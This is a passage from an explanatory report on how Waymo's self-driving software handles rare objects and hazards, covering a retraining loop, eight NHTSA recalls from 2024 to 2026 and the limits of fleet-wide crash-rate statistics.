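The tests may also miss the software's mistakes. Waymo says its driving software, its simulator and its "Critic", which judges how well the car drove, all derive from the same foundation model. Sharing a model is efficient, but if it represents some object badly, all three may get that object wrong in the same way. Testing the car with a few real props on a track would provide a check that doesn't depend on the model.

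A simulated failure is easier to interpret than a simulated success. If the car drives into a simulated elephant, engineers can look at what the software detected and fix a real weakness, even if the elephant's skin doesn't look quite realistic.

### From an odd event to a new release

Suppose a car brakes late for a ladder. The developer's correction loop has roughly six steps.

1. **Flag the event.** Software searches the fleet's recordings for hard braking, contact, calls to remote assistants, changing labels and objects that lidar detected but the camera network didn't.
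2. **Find similar recordings.** One ladder is too few to learn from. A model such as CLIP can rank stored images by their similarity to the flagged one or to the words "ladder on a road". The top 2,000 might contain 150 ladders.
3. **Label them.** Annotators need a rule for the new objects, and they may have to add boxes to older images in which ladders counted as background.
4. **Retrain.** The developer adds the new examples to the old data, because training only on ladders could make the network worse at everything else.
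5. **Test for lost performance.** The new version has to pass the old tests as well as the new ones.
6. **Release in stages.** A small part of the fleet runs the new version first.

Waymo describes a similar loop, but its account concentrates on driving behaviour. The Critic flags poor driving, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the simulator tests the result, which must pass a safety review before release. This process can correct a bad driving response, but it won't necessarily add a label for an object the network doesn't recognise.

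The flagging step misses failures that happen to do no harm, such as when a car passes a metre from an undetected ladder without braking, touching anything or calling for help. Developers can catch some of these cases by running a larger network over the recordings afterwards, because it has more time and can use images from when the car was closer to the object.

In the fifth step, an improved total can hide new errors. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 10,000 recorded pedestrians and the new one misses 90. The new version may have found 40 of the people the old one missed but missed 30 that the old one found. If most of those 30 are children near railings, which look a bit like ladders, the developer shouldn't release the new version.

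Waymo's school-bus recall shows how an update can cause a new failure. The software already had a rule to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software then sometimes treated the car as blocking a stopped school bus, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Neither the rule nor the new prediction method was obviously dangerous by itself. Waymo released a correction between 5 and 17 November 2025 and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

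The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's fix failed, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it was in place. Some of those violations could have other causes, such as the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin.

### Eight recalls and where the software failed

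A robotaxi recall is usually a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive, because the company owns the cars and can change them remotely. The table covers eight Waymo recalls. The figures for the first six come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA, and those for the last two come from news reports about the filings.

| Recall | Filed | Driving systems | Where the software failed |
|---|---|---|---|
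| Towed pickup | February 2024 | 444 | prediction |
| Utility pole | June 2024 | 672 | judging the harm of a collision |
| Chains and gates | May 2025 | 1,212 | recognition or response |
| School buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | response, after a change to prediction |
| Flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | response |
| Closed freeway lanes | June 2026 | 3,871 | recognition, response or both |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | at least partly recognition |
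| Police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | remembering a command |

Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup several minutes apart. The pickup was facing backwards and at an angle, partly in the lane beside the tow truck. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the cause was a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, not a failure to detect it. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so two cars that encounter the same object don't give independent results.

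In May 2024 a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. The crash report to NHTSA put its speed at 8 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only if the pole stood within the road with no hard edge marked on the map, the perception system gave it a "low damage score", it was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. The software must have detected something to score it, but apparently treated the pole as an object the car did not need to avoid.

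Waymo changed both the software and the map. The map correction helps cars avoid mapped poles but not a pole that has since fallen into the road, so the software change matters more for unfamiliar objects. Pulling over also has risks. According to *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post on the recall, ending a trip abnormally is notoriously difficult to make safe because the car may be doing it with faulty equipment, though nothing points to a fault in this case.

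In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes collisions with chains and gates to how its software either detected the barrier or responded to it, without specifying which. The report covers 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. Both explanations are plausible, because thin chains are hard for lidar to detect, while a closed gate is easy to detect but may look as if it is about to open.

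The flood recall is the clearest case of a car detecting a hazard but responding wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Geo News (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. Training on more labelled pictures of floods would have helped little, because the car had already recognised the water.

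Two months earlier, Waymo's simulated examples had included a flooded cul-de-sac on a quiet residential street, with furniture floating in the water. The real flood was on a faster road. A developer testing for floods should therefore vary the speed limit and the depth of the water as well as its appearance.

Waymo first kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent fix. In May it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

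### Closed lanes in June and again in November

The June 2026 recall followed 13 incidents. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that in April six cars in Phoenix didn't recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo said the software in those seven cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both.

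Press accounts simplify or change details in the filing. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* mentions only the recognition failure. CBT News counts eight incidents on 19 April, compared with five in the filing. Freedom Bunker describes the 3,871 systems as Waymo's whole fleet, but the filing covers only those capable of driverless driving on freeways.

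The first version of Waymo's filing, sent to NHTSA on 17 June, described the planned remedy only in general terms. The version of 2 July specifies that the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down is a sensible precaution because the car can do it without being certain that it is in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help. All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

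It didn't solve the problem. Eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US 101 (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder.

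Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese article on the recalls, attributes the first eight incidents to cars not correctly identifying lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. This is partly a recognition problem, but a detector can find and name every cone and police car and still not recognise that together they close the lane. Unlike a ladder, which needs only a box and a position, a closure has to be recognised from how several familiar objects are arranged.

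Tiền Phong also reports that Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, three days before the last three incidents. California's DMV banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped offering freeway rides everywhere it operates. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News. By the end of November, Waymo still had no permanent fix.

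CarComplaints' *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* describes an earlier NHTSA investigation, which ended in 2025 and found problems in construction zones. In the terms of ISO 21448, these problems were a known hazard well before the first closed-lane recall.

If cars with a new fix pass 500 closures without entering one, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% under the 3/n rule. A fleet that meets 10,000 closures a month could therefore enter up to 60 of them. The 500 closures would also have to differ in layout, lighting and the vehicles present, or they would count as fewer than 500 tests.

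The other November recall involved a police officer directing traffic. Tiền Phong reports that the car recognised the officer's command and stopped, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction ahead cleared, it drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that had been hidden. The software needed to retain the command until the officer changed it, just as it needs to keep track of a person who disappears under the front of the car. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

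### Fleet-wide crash rates

Waymo's strongest evidence of safety is its overall crash record. According to Tsui's presentation, through December 2025 its cars had about 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and just over 80% fewer crashes that caused any injury or set off an airbag. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, cites later company figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

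These reductions are large enough that modest errors in the comparison wouldn't erase them. But Waymo produced the figures itself, and the presentation doesn't include Waymo's method for calculating the human rate. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so an analyst has to estimate how many there were. Waymo's cars also avoid some roads and weather that people drive in. Finally, the average driver is a lower standard than the careful driver in British law.

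Even 170 million miles is too few to show that the cars have a lower death rate than American traffic as a whole, which has roughly one death per 80 million miles. If the cars had been involved in no fatal crashes, the upper limit on their rate under the 3/n rule would still be one per 57 million miles, which is higher than the American rate.

Crash rates are also a poor measure of how well the cars handle rare objects. If Waymo's cars had met one ladder per million miles and hit every one, they would have had 170 such collisions by the end of 2025. Most would probably have damaged only the car and the ladder, and the injury figures would hardly have changed. The 24 closed-lane incidents that led to the June and November recalls caused no reported collisions, so they don't appear in the crash rates.
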